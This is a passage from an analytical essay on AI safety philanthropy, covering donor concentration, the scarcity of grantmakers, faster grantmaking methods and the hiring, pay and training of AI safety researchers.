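As Transformer describes, FTX's collapse hurt organisations that had made plans based on grants they hadn't yet received. Organisations that already had their grants might also have to return money they had expected to spend on salaries, because the people responsible for repaying FTX's creditors reclaimed some grants.

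Kaufman told Transformer that the second problem won't recur. Anthropic sells a real product, and its employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody could take their donations back even if the whole AI industry failed. He is probably right, but his argument applies only to donations already made.

Suppose an employee promises a charity 10,000 shares when the price is $120. The charity expects $1.2 million and hires six people for a year at $200,000 each. If the price falls to $83 before the shares arrive, the shares will pay for only four of them. The charity can avoid this by hiring after it has received and sold the shares, but the work then starts months later.

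A fall in the price of AI shares could also reduce the wealth of old and new donors at the same time. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Although the new money would make AI safety less dependent on this couple, it would increase the field's dependence on the AI industry.

The two risks partly offset each other. If AI shares fall because progress has slowed, the field will have less money but more time. The worst case for AI safety would be if shares fell for another reason, such as a general market crash or stronger competitors, while AI kept improving as fast as before.

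### Why the value of a dollar depends on the donor

If Good Ventures already has more money than it can place, another dollar in its account may do little good this year, while the same dollar from someone else might do much more. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it believes it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the least promising AI safety grants Good Ventures still makes.

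Part of the explanation is that Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Good Ventures already funds the best of the projects it likes, so an outside donor can start with the best of those it rejects, which may have no funding. That could easily make the donor's grant several times as valuable.

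Some organisations also need money from particular kinds of donors. A right-of-centre policy group is more credible when its donors are right-of-centre, and a group that works on European policy is more credible when its donors are European. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives to stay independent, so it has to raise money from other donors.

Coefficient also says that an outside dollar can bring in another dollar from Good Ventures. Many of its best grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. If such a group receives $1 more from someone else, it can accept about $1 more from Good Ventures.

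This sounds as if it doubles the donation, but Good Ventures could have spent its dollar elsewhere. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in Good Ventures' marginal grant and v units at this group. The outside donor's own dollar adds v. The matching dollar also does v units here, but the 1 unit that it would have done elsewhere is lost. The total gain is:

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the group is exactly as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, v is 1 and the gain is also 1, so the match adds nothing. The outside dollar is worth twice as much as a marginal Good Ventures dollar if the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and five times as much if the group is three times as good.

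The match is worth more if Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have gone unspent. According to Muehlhauser, when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have given away usually go unspent for another year. If that delay made the money worthless, the outside donor would get credit for both dollars. The gain would be 2v, a twofold advantage even if the group is average. In practice, unspent money keeps some of its value, though less if transformative AI is close.

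Another of Coefficient's reasons is that independent donors can correct its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety funding when better AI models made such research more productive. The independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting this work. But donors can correct Coefficient's mistakes only if they judge for themselves, and many may prefer to ask Coefficient where to give. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to be the two main channels for the new money. If so, there will be many more donors but few more people deciding what to fund.

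Coefficient's last reason is that AI safety as a whole has too little money. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risks in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024, which would put the AI safety total at roughly $450 million to $750 million. This may be a good reason to give to AI safety, but it can't explain why an outside donor's dollar does more than one from Good Ventures, because a shortage of money makes both more valuable.

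The range of two to five is Coefficient's own judgment, and the post gives no calculation for it. Coefficient also has an interest in attracting donors, and it addressed the offer to people who could give at least $250,000 a year. But it sees more proposals than any other funder in the field, and it has little reason to exaggerate how weak its main donor's marginal grants are. A twofold advantage seems likely for donations to policy groups and watchdogs that need independent money. A fivefold advantage requires an exceptional project that Good Ventures won't fund. Donations to a technical research group that Coefficient already funds generously may have no advantage.

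The estimate also dates from October 2025, before Coefficient more than doubled its AI safety spending. As Good Ventures gives more, it probably has to fund weaker projects, which would raise the ratio without making an outside dollar more useful. New donors would lower the ratio by funding the projects that Good Ventures rejects. A donor in 2027 can't tell from the ratio alone how much good a grant does, so they should ask which projects still lack money.

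The total amount of money could matter more than who gives it. Suppose the field's annual budget rises from $1 billion to the $8 billion of the optimistic case above, while the number of skilled people stays the same. Under the formula for combining money and people, a dollar would then lose almost two-thirds of its value relative to a year of skilled work if the elasticity is 2, and more than 98% if it is 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a donor with a fivefold advantage would give dollars worth far less skilled work than Good Ventures's marginal dollar is worth today.

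## Choosing what to fund

A grantmaker has to find a project worth funding before this money can pay for skilled work. Grantmakers look for projects, judge them and sometimes create them on a funder's behalf. Several large funders say they can't hire enough grantmakers to spend the money they already have.

### From search to follow-up

Grantmakers usually start by searching for work to fund. They go to conferences, read new research and ask promising people what they would do with a million dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide. They also publish requests for proposals, which describe the work a funder wants and invite applications. A single request can bring in 500 projects.

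The grantmaker then vets the most promising proposals, asking how much each project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants could carry it out. Grantmakers in AI safety seldom calculate a project's full cost-effectiveness. They rely more on experience, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Since applicants may present themselves too favourably, grantmakers also talk to neutral experts and to people who have worked with the applicants. One grantmaker said he looked for the quickest reason to say no, so that weak applicants didn't wait for months and he could concentrate on the strong ones.

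Proposals often change during vetting. Hazell (2026), who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the grantmaker may ask for a larger budget for one part of the work, suggest another hire, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker. After paying the grant, the grantmaker stays in touch with the recipient, anywhere from once a year to every other week.

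Hazell calls this "passive" grantmaking because it starts with someone else's application. In "active" grantmaking, the funder works out what the field lacks, outlines a project that would supply it, and recruits a founder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser lists projects he would like to create this way, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more independent auditors. Coefficient has moved towards active grantmaking as its timelines have shortened, because many of the gaps it sees have attracted no good applications.

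Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. A grantmaker can sometimes renew support for a familiar group quickly, but may need months of strategy work and conversations to find one founder. Coefficient paused a request for proposals on AI governance partly to free up staff for active grantmaking. Grantmakers have other duties too. Hazell spent about a third of his time on work such as advising grantees, introducing people to each other and writing strategy memos.

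The two kinds of grantmaking can overlap. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient, gives an example in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They then founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, and raised money from private investors. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

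### The evidence for a shortage

The best evidence that grantmakers are scarce comes from Mendel's own team, which funds technical AI safety research. It made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. Mendel reports that the team thought each dollar was still doing about as much good. Good projects had probably gone without money in 2024 because nobody had time to find them. If the team had already been funding every good project, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably worse ones.

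This evidence has two weaknesses. The team judged its 2025 grants before the year was over, when most could not yet have produced results. Better AI models were also making technical research more productive during this period, so the supply of good projects may have grown for reasons unrelated to the new staff.

Hazell says his team was so busy that it regularly rejected proposals that were probably good enough to fund, or left them waiting too long. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower.

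Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He added that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often hires nobody else. When Coefficient offered Mendel his job, it told him it had nobody else left to ask.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were trying to recruit grantmakers. Mendel and Muehlhauser were advertising jobs on their own teams. Hazell was moving to another funder, the Astralis Foundation, and urged his readers to consider the career. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient. These people know the work best, but, as Aaron Scher noted in reply to Muehlhauser, almost every team believes it needs more staff.

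The hiring round produced mixed evidence. Coefficient extended its deadline because it had too few applications, yet it had received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one commenter posted in June. Both could be true if very few applicants met Coefficient's standard, but Coefficient chooses that standard. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient keeps it high partly because weaker hires would take up too much of their managers' time. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers. Mendel acknowledges that Coefficient may be making the wrong trade-off.

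### How many grantmakers $5 billion would take

Suppose donors want to give $5 billion a year to AI safety, about five times what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026. The number of grantmakers they need depends on how much money each one can grant a year.

| Grants per grantmaker each year | Where the rate comes from | Grantmakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Lower figure for a new hire at Coefficient | 167 |
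| $47 million | Coefficient's technical team in 2025, with three grant investigators | 107 |
| $100 million | Higher figure for a new hire at Coefficient | 50 |

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full-time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. The world already has enough grantmakers if there are 60 and each can move $100 million, but it needs nearly 140 more if there are 30 and each can move $30 million.

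The size of each grant matters as much as the number of grantmakers. One reader of Ransohoff's essay calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 to small American charities. At that size, giving away $5 billion would take 20,000 grants, and 60 grantmakers would each have to make more than one every working day. If the average grant were $10 million, each grantmaker would make about eight a year.

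Funders can therefore get by with few grantmakers by making very large grants, as long as some organisations can use that much money well. Coefficient is already moving in this direction. It made most of its AI safety and biosecurity grants above $20 million in 2026.

### Do funders need more grantmakers?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that money had to go unspent for lack of grantmakers. Replying to Muehlhauser, he named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR; Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; MATS, which trains new safety researchers; and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient had already funded almost all of them, so it wouldn't have needed to investigate them from scratch.

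Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. The organisation may want less of its income to come from Coefficient, or it may have useful plans that fall below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and be unable to recheck its needs every few months, or may have put it in a queue that nobody has time to work through. Only the last two reasons come from limited staff time, and a funder could solve both by giving trusted groups more money with less checking.

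Alexander's list of five groups adds up to $50 million, or 1% of $5 billion, so it doesn't settle the question alone. But Coefficient Giving's next steps support him. It shortened its investigations, removed steps from its approval process and encouraged its strongest grantees to submit larger plans. In August 2026 it committed as much money as in all of 2025. A single large grant may account for much of that month's total, but hiring alone could hardly explain a twelvefold rise in the monthly rate. Coefficient still says that staff time is its main constraint.

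Alexander has run into the problem himself. His grants programme, which isn't limited to AI safety, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He turned down some good ideas because his team couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, and others because there wasn't enough money.

Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and that about 50 are full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

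A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and said that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

His ratio is good evidence that looking after the existing field doesn't take many more grantmakers. The case for hiring more therefore depends on whether active grantmaking can create good organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist. Scher came to the same conclusion, and said he had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it.

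Some grants have had encouraging results. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. MATS began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

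However, funders chose these examples because they went well, and they haven't said how many of the founders they recruited have failed. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. MATS is better evidence for small, early grants than for recruiting founders, because the students already had the idea. MATS took years to reach its present size, and a project that starts now may not have that long.

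Another commenter, Buhl, who has some experience helping new organisations start, thought it was usually better to found one project than to persuade others to found a couple, because a founder's vision is hard to pass on and anyone talented enough to take it up is probably already doing something as good. Buhl also asked why Coefficient didn't simply vet its grants less thoroughly.

How thoroughly a grantmaker should vet depends on how much harm failed grants do. In an invented example, a grantmaker who vets thoroughly makes 10 grants a year, of which 7 succeed, while one who vets lightly makes 25, of which 13 succeed. If the failures only waste money that would otherwise have gone unspent, light vetting does almost twice as much good. But if each failure does as much harm as a success does good, thorough vetting is worth 4 successes a year (7 minus 3) and light vetting only 1 (13 minus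 12).

Light vetting therefore suits projects that can't do much damage, such as buying computing time for an established research group. It is riskier for political campaigns or research that might speed up AI development. In the same discussion, Ebenezer Dukakis cited Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI as an example of a decision that looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

Funders have partly taken Buhl's advice. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Coefficient later approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after first talking to him.

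### Faster ways to give money away

Many of the new donors will want to avoid building a large staff. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Asterisk's discussion that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and employ few people, but can usually manage only two of the three. He proposes that they pool their money through organisations such as Coefficient. This saves each donor from hiring a team, but gives the same few grantmakers even more work.

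**Temporary grantmakers.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recruits "recommenders" for a single round of grants. Each recommender states how much good an applicant's first dollars would do and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant got more. For example, a recommender might rate one group's first $200,000 at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 2, while rating every dollar to another group at 5. Acting alone, this recommender would give the first group $200,000 and then switch to the second. The recommenders discuss and revise their ratings, and Tallinn rates how much he wants to rely on each recommender. Software combines these ratings into suggested grants, which he can adjust.

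In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 recommenders suggested $34.3 million in grants, or about $2.9 million each (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The fund had expected $10–20 million in total. Alexander, who has sometimes been a recommender, says the work takes a month or two. If it is full-time, each recommender recommends grants at a rate of $17–34 million a year, which is close to Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new permanent grantmaker.

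The fund could probably have placed more money with the same people. It recommended only about $2.8 million in total for four of the five groups on Alexander's list. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the fund's recommendations for other donors, beyond what Tallinn was paying for.

The results depend heavily on who the recommenders are. The fund divides them into panels. In 2025, a panel of three recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, while the main panel of six recommended $46,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, the main panel recommended $1.42 million and the panel of three recommended $77,000. The method may explain part of the difference, since a group needs less from one panel if another has already funded it. Muehlhauser also said he had doubts because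 of things he knew about some recipients, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same decisions.

Temporary grantmakers don't always speed up the process for applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its full rounds take six to eight months. It also makes smaller "speculation grants" during the year, and most organisations receive this money within a month of approval. But both kinds of grant start from applications, so they do little to create the organisations that Coefficient thinks are missing.

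**Regranting.** A funder can also give a budget to independent experts and let them choose the recipients. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, does this and can complete grants in days, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Regranting can also draw on people who don't want to become full-time grantmakers. A critic of Coefficient's technical grants sent it a list of about ten researchers who might choose better grants. Many didn't want to give up their research but would have been interested in regranting.

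Small, fast grants are a good way to try out new people, but they can't use up billions of dollars. A thousand grants of $100,000 would come to only $100 million. They would also bring legal and administrative costs, which depend more on the number of grants than on their size.

**Prizes.** In notes for a talk, the head of Manifund (2025) complained that ordinary grants are slow, restrictive, and cover a project's costs instead of paying for its value. A prize pays for value, and the funder only has to judge finished work, which is easier than predicting whether a project will succeed. But a team needs salaries long before it can win. Manifund has experimented with "impact markets", where investors fund the work upfront and receive a share of any later prize. On short timelines, investors may doubt that the prize will come soon enough to be worth the risk.

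Coefficient Giving's public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. It also uses talent scouts and holds pitch days with other organisations. If this works, Coefficient's grantmakers could spend less time recruiting, but the scheme is too new to have results.

**Investment.** Funders can buy shares in companies whose products make AI safer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already offers companies either a grant or an investment, depending on the case. The main advantage of investing is that a successful company can raise its next round from ordinary investors, as Theorem did, and those investors do their own vetting. The funder may also get its money back and reuse it. But this works only where someone will pay for the product. An organisation that publishes free safety ratings of AI companies would probably still need donations.

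FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research, recommends making a few very large bets, as Warren Weaver did after taking over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver put about 80% of the division's budget into the new field of molecular biology for roughly two decades. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, and Rockefeller money had supported the work behind 15 of them. A small staff can get to know a single field well, so concentrating this way could let AI safety funders spend more with few grantmakers. But the Rockefeller money came an average of about 20 years before the prize. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2028 would have to choose the right field almost immediately and would have little time to notice a mistake.

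**AI-assisted review.** Current AI systems can read 500 proposals, compare budgets and search for similar projects far faster than a person. That should help most with applications, where reading is much of the work. It would help less with confidential references, since former colleagues may speak frankly only to someone they trust. It would also help less with persuading a researcher to leave a good job and found an organisation. In its account of how it sped up its grantmaking, Coefficient credits shorter investigations and simpler approvals, and doesn't mention AI.

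## Hiring people

Most AI safety grants pay for people's time, so the money achieves little until someone suitable takes the job. A funder can pay for newcomers' training, offer higher salaries to people who already have the skills, or start organisations that create new jobs.

More than 20 research fellowships will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risk from AI, so the fellowships may train as many people in one year as the whole field employs. Employers still struggle to fill senior posts because most fellows are beginners.

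### From first contact to independent research

A research fellowship usually pairs a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme from 28 September to 4 December. Each fellow got $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS's call for applications. The stipend and computing budget come to about $29,000 per fellow over the whole programme.

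People need very different amounts of preparation before they can do useful work. *AI safety researcher career review* describes Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. Finishing the PhD might have taken him six years. Ziegler already knew machine learning, and a beginner would need longer. But in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one participant reports that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

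After the fellowship, some fellows continue their projects for six months or more before they have to find a job. MATS found in a follow-up survey that 61% of a group who extended their projects after an early 2024 programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

| Stage | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | 6 weeks | 12 months |
| Waiting from application deadline to start | 4 months | 4 months |
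| Fellowship | 10 weeks | 3 months |
| Extension | None | 6 months |
| Finding a job | No wait | 5 months |
| Total | About 8 months | About 2½ years |

MATS now runs three programmes a year, so each rejection delays an applicant by about four months. Some people also take a second fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 11% had done so.

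People starting their first research job are not yet independent researchers, and Hazem counts new graduates as only a fraction of an average researcher for their first four years. On Hazem's figures, someone who starts learning in December 2026 and takes the quick route will begin work in August 2027. If AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, they will have contributed about six weeks of an average researcher's work. If that happens at the end of 2035, they will have contributed more than six years. On the slow route, they would contribute nothing by the end of 2027 and about four and a half years of work by the end of 2035.

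Some fellows do useful research while they train. Three-quarters of the 2024 group published their results in some form. But their mentors did part of the thinking and could have spent that time on their own research.

On very short timelines, money for people should go mainly to those who already have the skills, but even they take time to hire. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, the head of engineering at one technology firm said that AI posts that once took two to three months to fill now take four to six months or more. An organisation that starts looking for a senior researcher in December 2026 might therefore not have one in place until April or June 2027.

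### Which people are scarce

Many people want to become AI safety researchers. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 got offers. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and some programmes accept an even smaller share.

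Clay roughly estimates that 80% of former fellows still work in AI safety, but he did not formally define such work and counted only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field may be less likely to list it. Even if the figure was right for earlier fellows, it may not hold for the class of 2026, because employers would have to hire at least 1,600 more people for 80% of them to stay.

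Some of the people fellowships train will work for AI companies. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and more than 40% of its fellows later joined the company full-time, according to Longterm Wiki. In reply to a question about his data, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows he studied worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If those fellows help build more powerful models, training them may have increased AI risk.

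The most detailed recent account of what employers want comes from MATS, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They worked at a range of organisations, including AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses and government bodies. He summarised his impressions instead of counting answers, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

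Teichman found that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Many organisations therefore hire only people who can work almost alone from the start, even when they have money for more staff. Because a bad hire would use up so much supervision, they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, and a stranger with good qualifications has little chance. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

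MATS exists to train newcomers, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for them to find work. It may have more reason to stress the need for mentors. It accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, which suggests that the shortage is of very good mentors.

Several other kinds of staff are scarce too:

- **Research managers.** 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. A manager needs some knowledge of AI safety research, good interpersonal skills and management experience, though not exceptional research ability.
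- **Heads of operations.** Experienced operations managers usually know little about AI safety, while most people who know the field well have never run an organisation. Advertisements for non-research posts often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the basic requirements. Only about seven fellowships train people for such work, and they produce around 300 people a year.
- **Policy staff with technical knowledge.** Teichman's interviewees said many strong technical candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how Congress makes policy. They thought people learn this mainly by working in government. Some posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels.

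New laws could quickly make the shortage worse. A Massachusetts bill would require independent auditors to check AI companies' compliance every year and to assess the catastrophic risks of their models about every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to do this. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until independent groups had enough staff.

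### Would higher pay help?

AI companies pay far more than almost any non-profit. The non-profit METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional researchers. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Antena 3 reported in *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of pay for university postdocs and for the companies' best-paid researchers.

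| Position | Approximate yearly pay |
|---|---|
| University postdoc | $50,000 |
| MATS fellow, if the stipend lasted a year | $60,000 |
| METR researcher, base salary | $250,000–450,000 |
| Senior AI specialist in the wider market | $300,000–650,000 |
| Average OpenAI employee, shares alone | $1.5 million |
| Best-paid company researchers | More than $30 million |

Government institutes are at a further disadvantage because they have no shares to offer. Irwin reports that most people working on independent auditing in the United States expect bureaucracy and politics to hinder the staffing of a government programme. State governments also have smaller budgets than the federal government.

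METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. An earlier advertisement offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and by September 2026 its highest advertised salary had reached $503,000. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised plenty of money. METR had about 35 employees.

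This is weak evidence that pay doesn't work, because METR hasn't matched the companies' total pay. Its highest advertised salary is a third of what the average OpenAI employee received in shares alone. That salary is closer to what Google's DeepMind spent per employee in 2014, which was around $345,000 according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

Donors could afford to test much higher salaries. Paying 35 people $2 million each would cost $70 million a year, about as much as the $71 million in commitments that METR recently secured over six months. If donors gave AI safety $5 billion a year, they could pay 2,500 people at that rate. OpenAI paid one researcher nearly that much when it was still a non-profit, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*.

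Higher pay can move people between employers. Technology companies recruit AI safety researchers especially aggressively, according to TechTarget's sources, and Meta offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years. But the field gains little if one safety group hires from another, and much more if the recruit would otherwise have worked on something unrelated or on making AI more powerful.

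METR shows that it is possible to recruit from outside the field, though people disagree about how much METR has done so. Someone involved in its hiring said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A reader replied that he recognised about half of the names on its staff list from four to eight years around the field. Both may be right, since many people are involved in the field for years without working in it full-time.

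Pay is less effective at keeping people who disagree with their employer. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, could have earned hundreds of millions of dollars by staying, but he left to found his own company amid tensions with Meta's new head of AI. There is little direct evidence on retention bonuses at AI safety organisations. Safety researchers may care more than most people about what their work achieves, in which case a bonus would do less to keep them and a change of research direction would do more.

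Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that very high salaries draw young researchers out of universities and encourage a "myth of lone genius", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026). This could make it harder for safety organisations to hire later, because universities train many of the people they will want. The loss matters less on short timelines, because few of today's students would finish their training in time.

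### Spending money to find people

A shortage of talent may be partly due to spending too little money on looking for it. Professional basketball teams investigate almost anyone who is seven feet tall, because such people are rare and valuable. If people who can do good AI safety research are just as rare, that is a reason to spend more on finding them.

Current selection methods probably miss some good people. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three groups of fellows, the full applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in ratings. One coding test predicted who got in but barely predicted how well they did afterwards. These findings make selection look worse than it is, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. The weakest applicants, whom it had turned away, might have scored much lower. Still, luck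 seems to decide many of the outcomes among strong applicants.

Trying out more people would help. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship. At MATS's rates for stipends and computing, trials for 500 people would cost about $6 million, which large donors could easily afford. But an experienced researcher would have to assess each candidate. If each researcher could assess five people, the trials would need 100 researchers, about as many as there are mentors in MATS's summer programme. Spending more on the search would therefore take more time from people who are already too busy.

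Money may go further when funders spend it on people with long careers in other fields. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that staff with no recruitment expertise often do the hiring. They aren't sure what a good candidate looks like, so they prefer people they already know. An organisation could pay a specialist to fix this within weeks. Coefficient Giving also offers career-change grants, which *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends especially to mid-career people.

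New organisations could employ some of the people existing ones turn away. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that starting them would be worthwhile even if more than half failed. Many of their staff would otherwise have no way to contribute, or might take jobs making AI more capable. If an organisation failed, its staff could take the experience they had gained to another safety group. This works best for experienced people who can lead the new organisation themselves. A group made up only of recent fellows would need the same scarce supervisors as everyone else.

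Some people doubt that money can solve the problem, because judgment takes years to develop. Teichman's interviewees found "research taste", the ability to choose promising projects and drop weak ones without constant advice, the hardest quality to teach. Epoch AI gives an example of why several very good researchers may not replace an excellent one. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. An excellent researcher learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers may not help, because they could all learn the same two things.

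How well this applies to safety work depends on whether people can divide it up. Ten ordinary auditors can check ten companies, but they would find it harder to replace one person who knows which dangerous behaviour to test for next. Epoch AI also points out that small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a billion users. A researcher who earns 100 times as much as a postdoc may be only slightly better, so safety groups that can't afford the most famous people may lose less than the salaries suggest.

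Money can fill gaps in knowledge about AI safety faster than gaps in judgment. An experienced security engineer or a former congressional aide can learn the main ideas of the field in a few months, while a new graduate may need years to develop comparable judgment. If transformative AI is two or three years away, a funder who wants more senior staff should look mainly for experienced people from other fields.

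### How AI tools change who is worth hiring

AI tools are making experienced people more productive. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

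AI has been less useful where success is hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An organisation that designs tests of AI systems therefore still needs people to decide what to measure, even if AI can write most of the code.

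Teichman's interviewees saw the same difference among their own staff. Senior engineers noticed when AI had produced badly designed code and told it how to improve. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. At the time, most still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing line of research, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could start new lines to become more valuable within two years.

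The economics of delegation explain much of this. Suppose a senior researcher would need ten hours to run an experiment but only three to explain it to a junior colleague and check the result, so delegating saves seven hours. If an AI agent cuts the senior researcher's own time to two hours, delegating to the junior colleague takes an hour more of the senior researcher's time than using the agent. The junior colleague is just as able as before, but is now worth hiring only if they can use AI with less supervision, or if the organisation wants to train them for later.

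These interviews took place in late 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that junior staff failed to notice, which would make those staff more useful, but the models may also leave them less to do. Epoch AI expects people with deep research intuition and years of management experience to gain the most, because research increasingly consists of directing many AI systems at once.

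If organisations stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to become seniors. That would be a serious loss if transformative AI is 20 years away. If it is two years away, most of today's juniors won't become seniors in time, and senior staff might do more good by doing research or hiring experienced people than by training juniors.

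## Buying AI labour and computing power

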